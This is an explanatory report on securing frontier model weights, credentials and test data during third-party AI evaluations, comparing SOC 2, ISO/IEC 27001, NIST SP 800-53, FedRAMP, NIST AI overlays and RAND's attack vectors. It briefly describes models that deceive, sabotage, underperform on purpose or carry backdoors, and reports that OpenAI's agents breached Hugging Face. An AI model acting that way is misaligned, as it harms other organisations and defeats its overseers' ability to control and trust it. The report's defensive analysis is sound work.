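# Security standards for sensitive AI models and how they apply to evaluation platforms

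## What an AI evaluation has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, usually a large language model. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. Customers use these closed models through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

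Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and they increasingly bring in outsiders to do the same. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes what these evaluators look for: whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it deceives or sabotages, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries hard to break them. Some evaluators are private organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Others belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards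 and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concerned the AI agents these companies use internally.

Every such test makes secrets accessible to more people and machines. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and should show that they can protect it before they receive it. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with little access and little time are more likely to miss a model's dangerous abilities.

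### The assets

The weights are the first thing to protect, because a thief who copies them once has the whole model. Evaluators often also work with checkpoints, which are versions the developer saved during training, or with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A thief who copied a helpful-only version would have a model that answers requests the public product refuses.

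A rival can gain a good deal without obtaining the weights. Hurel and colleagues treat knowledge of training methods and data pipelines as a separate target, since an adversary with enough of it could build a similar model. A rival can also use a model's ordinary outputs through distillation, which means sending the model very large numbers of queries and training a copy on the replies. OpenAI stated in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

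Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that open an account, and an endpoint is the network address where a model receives requests. Someone who steals an evaluator's key can use an unreleased model through its endpoint for as long as the key works, possibly with the safety filters off, but does not get the weights. Attackers do target keys held by partner firms. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which intruders stole access tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, the business platform to which the chatbot had trusted access.

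Evaluators should keep test questions and answers secret, including from the model's developer. If they get into training data, the model can learn the answers, and its next score then measures memory instead of ability.

Transcripts record what the evaluator asked and what the model replied, so they contain both sides' secrets. As Charnock and colleagues point out, they may include details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. A leak could therefore do harm even if the model itself stayed secure. Findings also need protection, because a report that a particular method gets past a model's filters is as useful to an attacker as to the developer until the developer fixes the weakness.

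### Where the test runs

Who guards each asset depends on where the test takes place. In remote querying, the model runs on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends it prompts over a network. In on-site testing, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer's environment. In a weight transfer, the developer sends the model to the evaluator or to a machine that neither side controls. The table shows who holds each asset by default, though a contract can change the details.

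| Arrangement | Weights and checkpoints | Credentials | Test questions and answers | Transcripts and findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote querying | Developer | Developer issues them, evaluator stores them | Evaluator; the questions pass through the developer's servers, the answers need not | Evaluator; the developer can log the same exchanges |
| On-site work | Developer | Developer issues accounts on its own systems | Evaluator brings them onto the developer's machines | Developer's systems hold the records; the contract settles what the evaluator may take out |
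| Transfer of weights | Developer, plus a copy with the evaluator or on the neutral machine | Evaluator, or whoever runs the neutral machine | Evaluator; the developer need not see them | Evaluator |

Outside evaluators usually query models remotely. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) found that outside assessors could mostly only send queries and read outputs, and Charnock and colleagues described much the same in January 2026. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

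On-site work is newer. Tlaie and Farrell preferred it for security because the developer keeps full control over weights and training data. But in March 2025 they called it unfeasible for the time being, because states might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body existed to oversee the visits. Companies have since arranged it by private agreement. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and is developing three tiers that govern both access and the right to publish.

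OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may have access to there, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

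How much access the outside assessors really get is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but came to the same conclusion about the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it selects the employees with whom the team may speak. Each of these restrictions reduces both what an assessor could leak and what an assessor could find.

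Transferring weights is the rarest arrangement, at least for closed models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted full access to the internals of a closed model, so it is unlikely that any had taken a copy away. Goodfire's researchers will now analyse models during training runs, but they will do so at OpenAI. Transferred weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A neutral machine could reduce the risk of a leak if it had a secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts memory so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs there. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical route, though in March 2025 it was still unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of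 parameters.

### How deep the access goes

Where a test runs does not determine how much of the model the evaluator sees. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. It still includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the option to turn off safety filters, for at least 20 business days. An evaluator can put hazardous biology questions to a helpful-only version, where a poor answer is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge than a refusal.

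AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose, and can read log-probabilities, which show how likely each piece of text was under the model. A typical AL2 test is to fine-tune a model on examples from a dangerous field and check whether it shows an ability that prompting alone did not bring out.

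AL3 gives an evaluator white-box access and comprehensive information for more than 20 business days. This includes access to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and its gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the calculation would alter the result. The evaluator can train a simple detector, called a probe, on the activations to look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

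Hurel and colleagues adopt the same levels but add reading and changing the weights to AL3, whereas the list by Charnock and colleagues does not include the weight files. The difference matters for custody because an evaluator can run whatever calculations a test needs on the weights without possessing them, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. AL3 is therefore possible through an API or on site, without transferring the weights.

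Deeper access exposes more of a model. Log-probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its architecture, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct some of its parameters. But Charnock and colleagues note that some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), are very hard to detect from outside, even for an evaluator with the full training dataset. They judge that developers can clearly provide AL2 today with existing safeguards. Their account of current practice is based on public information, so private arrangements may go further.

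### Attack, accident and the model itself

Hurel and colleagues separate three sources of harm. The most familiar is deliberate attack by state-sponsored groups, criminals, competitors or insiders. Evaluation adds another kind of insider, because one organisation may test the models of several rival developers. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

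A security breach can begin by accident, without an attacker. Tlaie and Farrell's scenarios include an API key posted publicly by mistake, an evaluator who stores credentials in an unsecured repository, and a misconfigured testing environment that leaks one project's data to another. They rate each threat on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's capacity and one for how far the threat depends on intent. The posted key rates lowest on both scales, and espionage by a state rates highest. Defences against the best-resourced attackers do little good if anyone can find the key with a search engine.

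The remaining source is misbehaviour by the model itself, when it acts against its developer's intentions without outside interference. Hurel and colleagues define this category in their May 2026 paper but largely set it aside to focus on what people do. In July, OpenAI's agents breached another company, Hugging Face. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Security planners ordinarily assume that what they are protecting stays passive. But a model under test may run code, hold credentials and reach a network, so an evaluation platform has to contain the model as well as protect it.

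Evidence on how often evaluations go wrong is limited. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and rate each kind of access against each kind of risk in a matrix. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, that companies disclose few incidents, and that the real-world examples they cite do not necessarily come from evaluations.

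### What binds the parties

Four kinds of document set out how developers and evaluators should guard these assets, and some are more binding than others. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can enforce it. A standard is a published set of requirements that an expert body has agreed on, and it becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it. A voluntary framework is a set of commitments that an organisation chooses to make and can later change or drop. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but it can be very specific. For example, one seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

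A control is a single security requirement in any of these documents. For example, a contract might reserve an evaluator's API key for two named testers, restrict its use to the evaluator's own network, and require the developer to log every query. These controls address the three questions behind all the others: who may access the asset, where it may go, and how anyone can check that these limits are followed.

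## General security standards and what meeting them shows

A contract can require an evaluator to guard an API key or a copy of a model, but the developer still has to find out whether the evaluator can do so. Inspecting every partner's systems takes time and skilled staff, so companies tend to rely on an outside body that has checked the partner against a published standard. The standards in common use were written for customer records, government files and business software, not for frontier models.

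### What each standard requires and who checks it

SOC 2 is an auditor's report in a format defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes one of its systems and the controls it has chosen for it, and an independent accounting firm judges whether those controls meet the institute's Trust Services Criteria. The 61 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only the 33 security criteria are compulsory. These are broad. For example, one requires the company to restrict access to its protected information with suitable software and system design, and the company decides what is suitable.

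A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year, and lists any exceptions. Companies normally show the report only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. A developer who sees SOC 2 mentioned on an evaluator's website still needs the report to learn which system the auditor examined, which categories the audit covered, and what exceptions the auditor found.

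ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to decide which of its activities are in scope, assess the risks to them, choose controls that reduce those risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 93 controls, from background checks on staff to the separation of networks. The organisation must compare its chosen controls with this list and record in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. A certification body then audits the organisation and issues a certificate valid for three years, with a shorter audit every year in between. The auditors check that the organisation assesses its risks and acts on them, but they do not require a fixed level of protection.

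The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a far more detailed catalogue, SP 800-53. The current version contains 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. The largest families are system and communications protection, with 139 entries, and access control, with 131. An enhancement strengthens a base control and has a number in brackets. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce the access permissions that the organisation has approved, and AC-3(2) also requires two people to approve certain actions. The catalogue dates from 2020, and its latest changes came in release 5.2.0 in August 2025, according to the page for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

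No organisation applies all 1,014 entries in SP 800-53. An organisation rates its system low, moderate or high according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, then starts from the matching baseline. In its 2022 blog analysis *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls*, Heuristiqs counted 149 entries in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. Release 5.2.0 did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. US law requires federal agencies to use the catalogue for their own systems. Assessors examine each system, and a senior official who accepts the remaining risk signs an authorisation to operate it. A private company can follow SP 800-53 voluntarily, but NIST issues no certificate for doing so.

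FedRAMP is the US government's programme for vetting cloud services before agencies use them. It builds on SP 800-53 with its own, somewhat larger baselines, which had 156, 323 and 410 entries in the versions published in 2023. Under the consolidated rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, a provider must be assessed by an independent firm that the programme recognises, and one route also requires sponsorship by a federal agency. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* now marks controls with the certification classes to which they apply (B, C or D). There is also a Class A, and on 1 July FedRAMP (2026) removed the annual independent assessment from its mandatory rules for that class. A buyer therefore needs to know which class of certification a cloud service has.

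SP 800-171 is a shorter NIST standard for private organisations that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. The current version, Revision 3 of May 2024, has 97 requirements. The US Defense Department checks its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 has only 15 basic requirements. Level 2 still uses the 110 requirements of Revision 2. Depending on the contract, a company at Level 2 either assesses itself or hires an authorised assessor, and the result lasts three years if the company confirms its compliance every year. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can get conditional status, but it must close the gaps within 180 days. Level 3 adds 24 stricter requirements to Level 2's, and government assessors check them.

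A developer's weights are not normally controlled unclassified information, which is information that belongs to the government or that somebody handles on its behalf. An evaluator could therefore hold an unreleased model without being subject to SP 800-171. A developer could still write the standard's requirements into a contract and apply them to its weights instead of government information.

| Standard | Current version | Number of requirements | Who checks | What results | What is in scope |
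|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Criteria of 2017, guidance revised in 2022 | 61 criteria, of which 33 are compulsory | Accounting firm | Auditor's report, usually confidential | The system the company describes |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022, amended in 2024 | 93 controls in the annex | Certification body | Certificate for three years | The activities the organisation names |
| SP 800-53 | Revision 5, release 5.2.0 (2025) | 1,014 controls and enhancements; baselines of 149, 287 and 370 | Assessors working for the agency | Authorisation to operate | One information system |
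| FedRAMP | Consolidated rules of 2026 | 156, 323 and 410 in the baselines of 2023 | Recognised independent assessor | FedRAMP certification | One cloud service |
| SP 800-171 | Revision 3 (2024) | 97 | Depends on the contract | No certificate of its own | Systems that hold or protect controlled unclassified information |
| CMMC Level 2 | Rule of 2024, using SP 800-171 Revision 2 | 110 | The company or an authorised assessor | CMMC status for three years | The contractor's systems that hold or protect such information |
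| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | 38 controls in the annex | Certification body | Certificate for three years | The AI activities the organisation names |

A standard with more controls is not necessarily stricter, because one ISO control may cover what SP 800-53 divides among a dozen. NIST publishes tables that match its catalogue to ISO/IEC 27001, but warns against treating matching entries as equivalent, because the matches are not always one-to-one and involve judgement.

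ISO/IEC 42001 is the only standard in the table specific to AI, so its certificate is the easiest to misread. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of how a system affects people, documentation across the life cycle and attention to data quality. It lists security among the aims and risks the organisation should consider, and one control covers event logging. It has no control on protecting model weights and sets no technical requirements for encryption, network boundaries or two-person approval. It leaves those matters to other standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, which an organisation can use alongside it. A developer will therefore learn little from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone about whether an evaluator could prevent someone with a stolen password from stealing a model.

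### Blanks that each organisation fills in

Two organisations can meet the same control and end up with very different protection, because many entries in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, AC-3(2), reproduced in *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, requires organisations to "enforce dual authorization" for "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions". Tenable's *AC 3(2)* explains that dual authorisation means two authorised people must approve a command before the system carries it out. NIST includes the control to reduce the risk from insiders, but each organisation decides which commands need a second person's approval.

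Suppose two evaluators each hold a copy of an unreleased model, and each must choose which actions need a second person's approval. The first chooses deleting backups. One of its administrators can't erase the stored copies alone, but can copy the weights to a portable drive without asking anyone. The second chooses copying model weights. Its administrator could delete the backups alone, but would need an accomplice to steal the model. An assessor would check that each evaluator had defined its actions and that the system required a second approval for them, so both would pass.

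The first evaluator's choice is sensible for many organisations. A ransomware attacker who destroys the backups of a hospital or a bank can halt its operations. For model weights, theft is more damaging than loss, because the developer still has its own copy if the evaluator's is destroyed, but a theft cannot be undone. An evaluator that took its answers from an ordinary company's security plan could therefore comply with the control and still entrust the weights, its most valuable asset, to one person.

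Even an entry such as "copying model weights" needs more detail to work. Automatic backups copy the weights, and so do snapshots of a virtual machine that has the model in memory. A version that the evaluator has fine-tuned contains most of what the original did. A careful entry would cover all of these and state whether the second approval may come from a colleague of the requester, somebody from another team or a member of the developer's staff.

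A third evaluator might not have the control at all. AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve certain actions, is in none of NIST's baselines, so an organisation can implement all 370 entries of the high baseline without it.

One remedy is to have someone other than the applicant fill the blanks. FedRAMP does this for some of them and lists the assigned values in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. In AC-6(3), a control on remote access to powerful commands, the first blank sets which commands are restricted, and FedRAMP has filled it with "all privileged commands", according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(3) Network Access to Privileged Commands (H)*. The provider still fills the second blank, which defines the "compelling operational needs" that justify remote access. In 2025 the Defense Department published its own values for the blanks in SP 800-171 Revision 3. Neither programme was designed for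 model weights, and the draft SL5 standard is an attempt to set requirements specifically for them.

Another approach is to describe a result and let the provider show how it achieves that result. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) includes an indicator under which every account, human or otherwise, gets only the permissions it needs and only when it needs them. An evaluation platform could apply this by opening a tester's access at the start of a session and closing it at the end. But someone still has to decide how much access a test needs, and for a frontier model the evaluator and the developer may disagree.

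SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 have few such blanks because they let the organisation choose whole controls. A SOC 2 report describes the controls the auditor tested, so a developer can check whether any of them covers copying model weights. An ISO certificate is usually only a page or two long, so to check the same thing the developer would have to ask for the Statement of Applicability and probably the internal procedures behind it.

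### Which systems a certificate covers

Scope can matter more than the blanks. Suppose an evaluator obtains an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for "research services at the London office". The auditors examine the laptops, office network, email system and document store. But the evaluator runs its tests on a cluster of specialised processors rented from a cloud company, and it left that cluster out of scope. The certificate is valid, but the developer learns nothing from it about the machines that will run the model.

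The omission may have an honest explanation. A small organisation may certify its office first because customers ask about it, or it may have built the cluster after the audit. The second case is likely in this field because evaluations are often short and a platform may exist only for one project. A Type 2 report that covers January to December gives no evidence about a cluster set up the following March.

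Reliance on suppliers creates another gap. SOC 2 allows a company to leave a supplier's controls out of its report, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then describes the evaluator's own accounts and procedures and refers the reader to the cloud provider for the rest. A FedRAMP certification covers the cloud service as the provider runs it, but the customer remains responsible for its own passwords, permissions and network settings. An evaluator using a certified cloud can still expose a model to the internet by getting one of those settings wrong, the kind of accident Tlaie and Farrell describe.

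The age of an assessment also matters. If a provider's initial assessment is out of date but no more than nine months old, FedRAMP allows an assessor to review only what has changed since. That may be reasonable for a cloud service that changes slowly, but an evaluator may rebuild its test environment several times in nine months.

Under SP 800-53, the organisation also rates its own system's sensitivity. The moderate and high baselines differ by 83 entries, so the rating determines much of the protection. NIST's rating rules cover harm to the organisation's operations and assets and to individuals. An evaluator that considers only its own losses could rate a platform moderate, even though someone who stole the model might use it to hurt people unconnected to the evaluator or the model's developer.

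Which organisation's security documents matter depends on where the test takes place. When METR's staff work on Anthropic's hardware, Anthropic's certificates cover most of the equipment, and METR's own security matters mainly for what its staff take away with them. If the evaluator queries the model remotely, its documents need to cover the systems that store its key and transcripts. If the developer hands over a copy of the weights, the evaluator's documents need to cover its test cluster, and a report that covers only its office is nearly useless.

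### What governs the evaluators themselves

Government evaluators come under their governments' rules. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, so the law requiring federal agencies to apply SP 800-53 also covers its systems. This matters more as developers send it more models. In May 2026, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But agencies do not usually publish the file behind an authorisation to operate. The public can infer that the catalogue applies to CAISI, but cannot see how CAISI rated its test platform or which actions, if any, it requires two people to approve under AC-3(2).

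The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British departments assess their critical systems through the GovAssure scheme, which uses the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. The framework describes outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as knowing and controlling who can use its systems. Whether GovAssure covers the institute's test platform depends on which systems the department designates as critical.

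Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular (which tests models' hacking abilities) come under one of these standards only if they adopt it or a contract requires it. As with any other company, if an evaluator makes only a general claim of compliance, the developer still needs to know the name and version of the standard, the date, the scope and what the evaluator entered where the standard leaves blanks. Accreditation designed for AI evaluators would be a separate kind of check.

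### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has started to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance derived by tailoring a baseline. Whoever writes an overlay can select controls, reword them, explain how they apply and fill in the values they leave blank. An overlay for frontier evaluation could therefore name the copying of weights as an action that requires two people, which AC-3(2) does not do on its own.

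The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

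NIST proposes five use cases for its control overlays. Four are for organisations that use AI: generative systems such as a chat assistant, predictive systems, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth is for AI developers and comes closest to covering the custody of a frontier model. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would connect the SP 800-53 controls with two other NIST documents. SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and gives good practices for securing them. The other document is a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. NIST says the overlays will also address model weights, but it has not yet published controls for them.

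NIST's schedule for the overlays has slipped. It first aimed to issue a public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the group responsible, told a conference in May that the overlay for predictive AI would come in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology. When NIST updated the project page in October, the January outline was still the newest document on it. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and notes that no organisation will have to use the overlays.

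The outline concerns predictive AI, and its two examples are a model that forecasts when machinery will fail and a model that screens job applicants. It covers eleven controls in some detail. For each, it gives the stages of the AI life cycle where the control applies, the protection NIST assumes is already in place, some guidance, and the known attacks the control addresses. The guidance on least privilege, the rule that nobody should have more access than their task requires, extends the rule from people to software. Training pipelines, services that run the model and monitoring agents should each have their own identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and processors. An evaluation platform could adopt this guidance with little change.

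The outline's eleven entries all add discussion and leave the control's wording unchanged, but only one recommends a value for a blank that organisations would otherwise fill in themselves. That entry is for RA-5, which requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities at a frequency it sets. NIST recommends scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are definite events that an evaluator could apply to each new checkpoint it receives, but the third still leaves the organisation to choose the interval.

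The outline's assumptions fit an unreleased frontier model poorly. SC-7(10), the control enhancement for stopping data from leaving a network, is outside the moderate baseline, and the outline applies it only to deployment and maintenance. The stated reason is that the impact of a theft "may be lower during development and training activities", when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This is plausible for a model that reads sensors on factory machines, which outsiders can first probe after it goes into use. But a frontier model can be at its most sensitive before release, when a helpful-only version exists, the developer has not finished its safeguards, and outside evaluators do much of their work. An evaluator that followed the outline literally would omit the control while holding the most dangerous version of the model.

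NIST's list of further controls under consideration includes AC-3 but not AC-3(2). NIST describes the list as incomplete, and the developer overlay may well take a different approach. In the outline, NIST also assumes that the organisation has rated its system moderate and put the moderate baseline in place, but it has said it will revisit this assumption. The overlays are meant to add to existing protection. According to MeriTalk, they are not full security frameworks and assume that safeguards such as access control and incident response are already in place.

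None of the eleven entries addresses outside evaluators; the only outside parties mentioned are vendors and companies that host a model. The controls under consideration include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, but that control concerns the system being tested and does not cover how the testers should protect a model on their own machines. An evaluator could follow the overlay as an organisation that uses AI, but it would have to work out what changes when the model belongs to someone else.

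### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other adaptation starts from its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve. For each result, the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) proposes a priority and advice for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It also lists related SP 800-53 controls for each result. The profile is less specific than an overlay because it does not fill in blanks or specify technical settings.

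For the first purpose, much of the draft's advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", a phrase it uses for stored data, data moving across a network and physical access to equipment. According to the draft, the dangers to stored data are new, but the remedies, such as encryption and backups, are the same as for any software. This is reasonable for basic failures, such as unencrypted disks or an unlocked server room, which an evaluator can recognize without AI-specific advice. But standard practices assume an ordinary attacker, and a state intelligence service that wanted a leading model would probably put in far more effort than the usual thief of business data.

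The draft is weaker on how to judge sensitivity. Megas and colleagues write that organisations should generally treat a model as being as sensitive as its training data and whatever information it can reach in use. That works for a model trained on medical records, because the model might reveal them. But a frontier model may have been trained largely on public text, and it is sensitive because of what it can do and how much it cost to train. An evaluator that applied the rule strictly might give a dangerous model a low sensitivity rating.

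Backups raise a similar difficulty. The draft recommends protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, so that an organisation can recover if somebody tampers with a model. This is sound advice for a developer, but each backup gives an evaluator with a borrowed copy another set of weights to guard and eventually delete, and the developer can send the model again if needed. The evaluator would do better to back up its test questions and results, which may not exist anywhere else.

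Some of the draft's advice suits evaluation well, such as giving AI systems traceable identities and separate permissions because they can interact with other systems in ways that are hard to predict. Agents can sometimes run arbitrary code, and under the draft, organisations should confine, monitor or remove this ability in most applications. An evaluation of hacking skills is one of the exceptions, because the model has to run code for the test to measure anything.

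The draft is for organisations that use AI, develop it, defend themselves with it or face attacks that use it. An evaluator fits the first description at least loosely, but the draft does not discuss organisations that test another company's unreleased model. The closest it comes is advice to learn from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and from joint tests with suppliers of models and data. This advice presents testing as a way for owners to improve their systems and sets no conditions for how testers store and protect what they receive.

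Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. At the time, Pillitteri expected the next version in the summer. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers only the December 2025 draft.

### The UK code and the European standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from their design to the disposal of their data and models. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code, and then a full European standard, EN 304 223, which came out around the turn of 2026. The code and the European standard both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

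Several of the provisions are relevant to evaluation. Developers and the organisations that run AI systems must protect sensitive data, including test data, against unauthorised access. Developers who open an API to outside customers or collaborators must add controls against attacks through it, such as query rate limits. When developers share parts of a model, they must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, so that recipients can check that they have the genuine version. This would help an evaluator who receives a checkpoint, although a hash does not protect against theft.

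The provisions specify what to protect and the aim, but not the method. For example, they do not set a figure for how slowly an API should respond or require two people to approve a copy of the weights. In this respect the two documents resemble SOC 2 more than SP 800-53, and two developers could comply with them in very different ways.

The code recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills, but it assigns those testers no duties. The roles it defines include the developer, the system operator, the data custodian and the end-user. An evaluator that runs a transferred model on its own infrastructure looks much like a system operator. One that only sends queries looks more like an end-user, a role with almost no security obligations, even though the evaluator may hold a key to an unreleased model with the safety filters off. The code also excludes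 academics who build and test systems purely for research and do not intend to deploy them. A university group that evaluates a frontier model might conclude that the code does not apply to it, so a developer that wants the group to follow the code should require this in the contract.

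## Security levels designed for model weights

ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 list controls, but an organisation that applies them does not learn which attackers it could withstand. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service needs to know this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, instead starts with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and sets out what a company would need to stop each class from stealing a frontier model's weights. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and on a search for real cases of each kind of attack.

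### Ways to steal a model

The researchers identified 38 attack vectors, which are routes an attacker could take towards the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
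| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training a copy on the model's replies |
| Reaching guarded data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that holds sensitive data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

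Attackers have already used most of these methods in real operations, and some are cheap. For example, RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

Evaluation can itself open several of the routes. A developer that sends its weights to an evaluator creates another copy, which may be less secure. A special endpoint for testers is another way in, and the evaluator becomes a vendor with access to information. Intruders have exploited such relationships before, as when they used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held tens of millions of background-check records.

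Recruiting a person can also be easier than it sounds because, according to RAND, an adversary can pose as anyone and tailor the story to the target's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might give documents to a spy posing as a transparency campaigner. Evaluators may well employ people with such views, and a background check for debts or a criminal record would not identify them.

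The five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, classify attackers by operation, not by organisation. A capable hacking group belongs to OC2 when it attacks at random and to a higher class when it puts real effort into one target. OC4 covers a leading state's standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful that such a state gives top priority.

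Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. The researchers generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight vectors were out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all of them.

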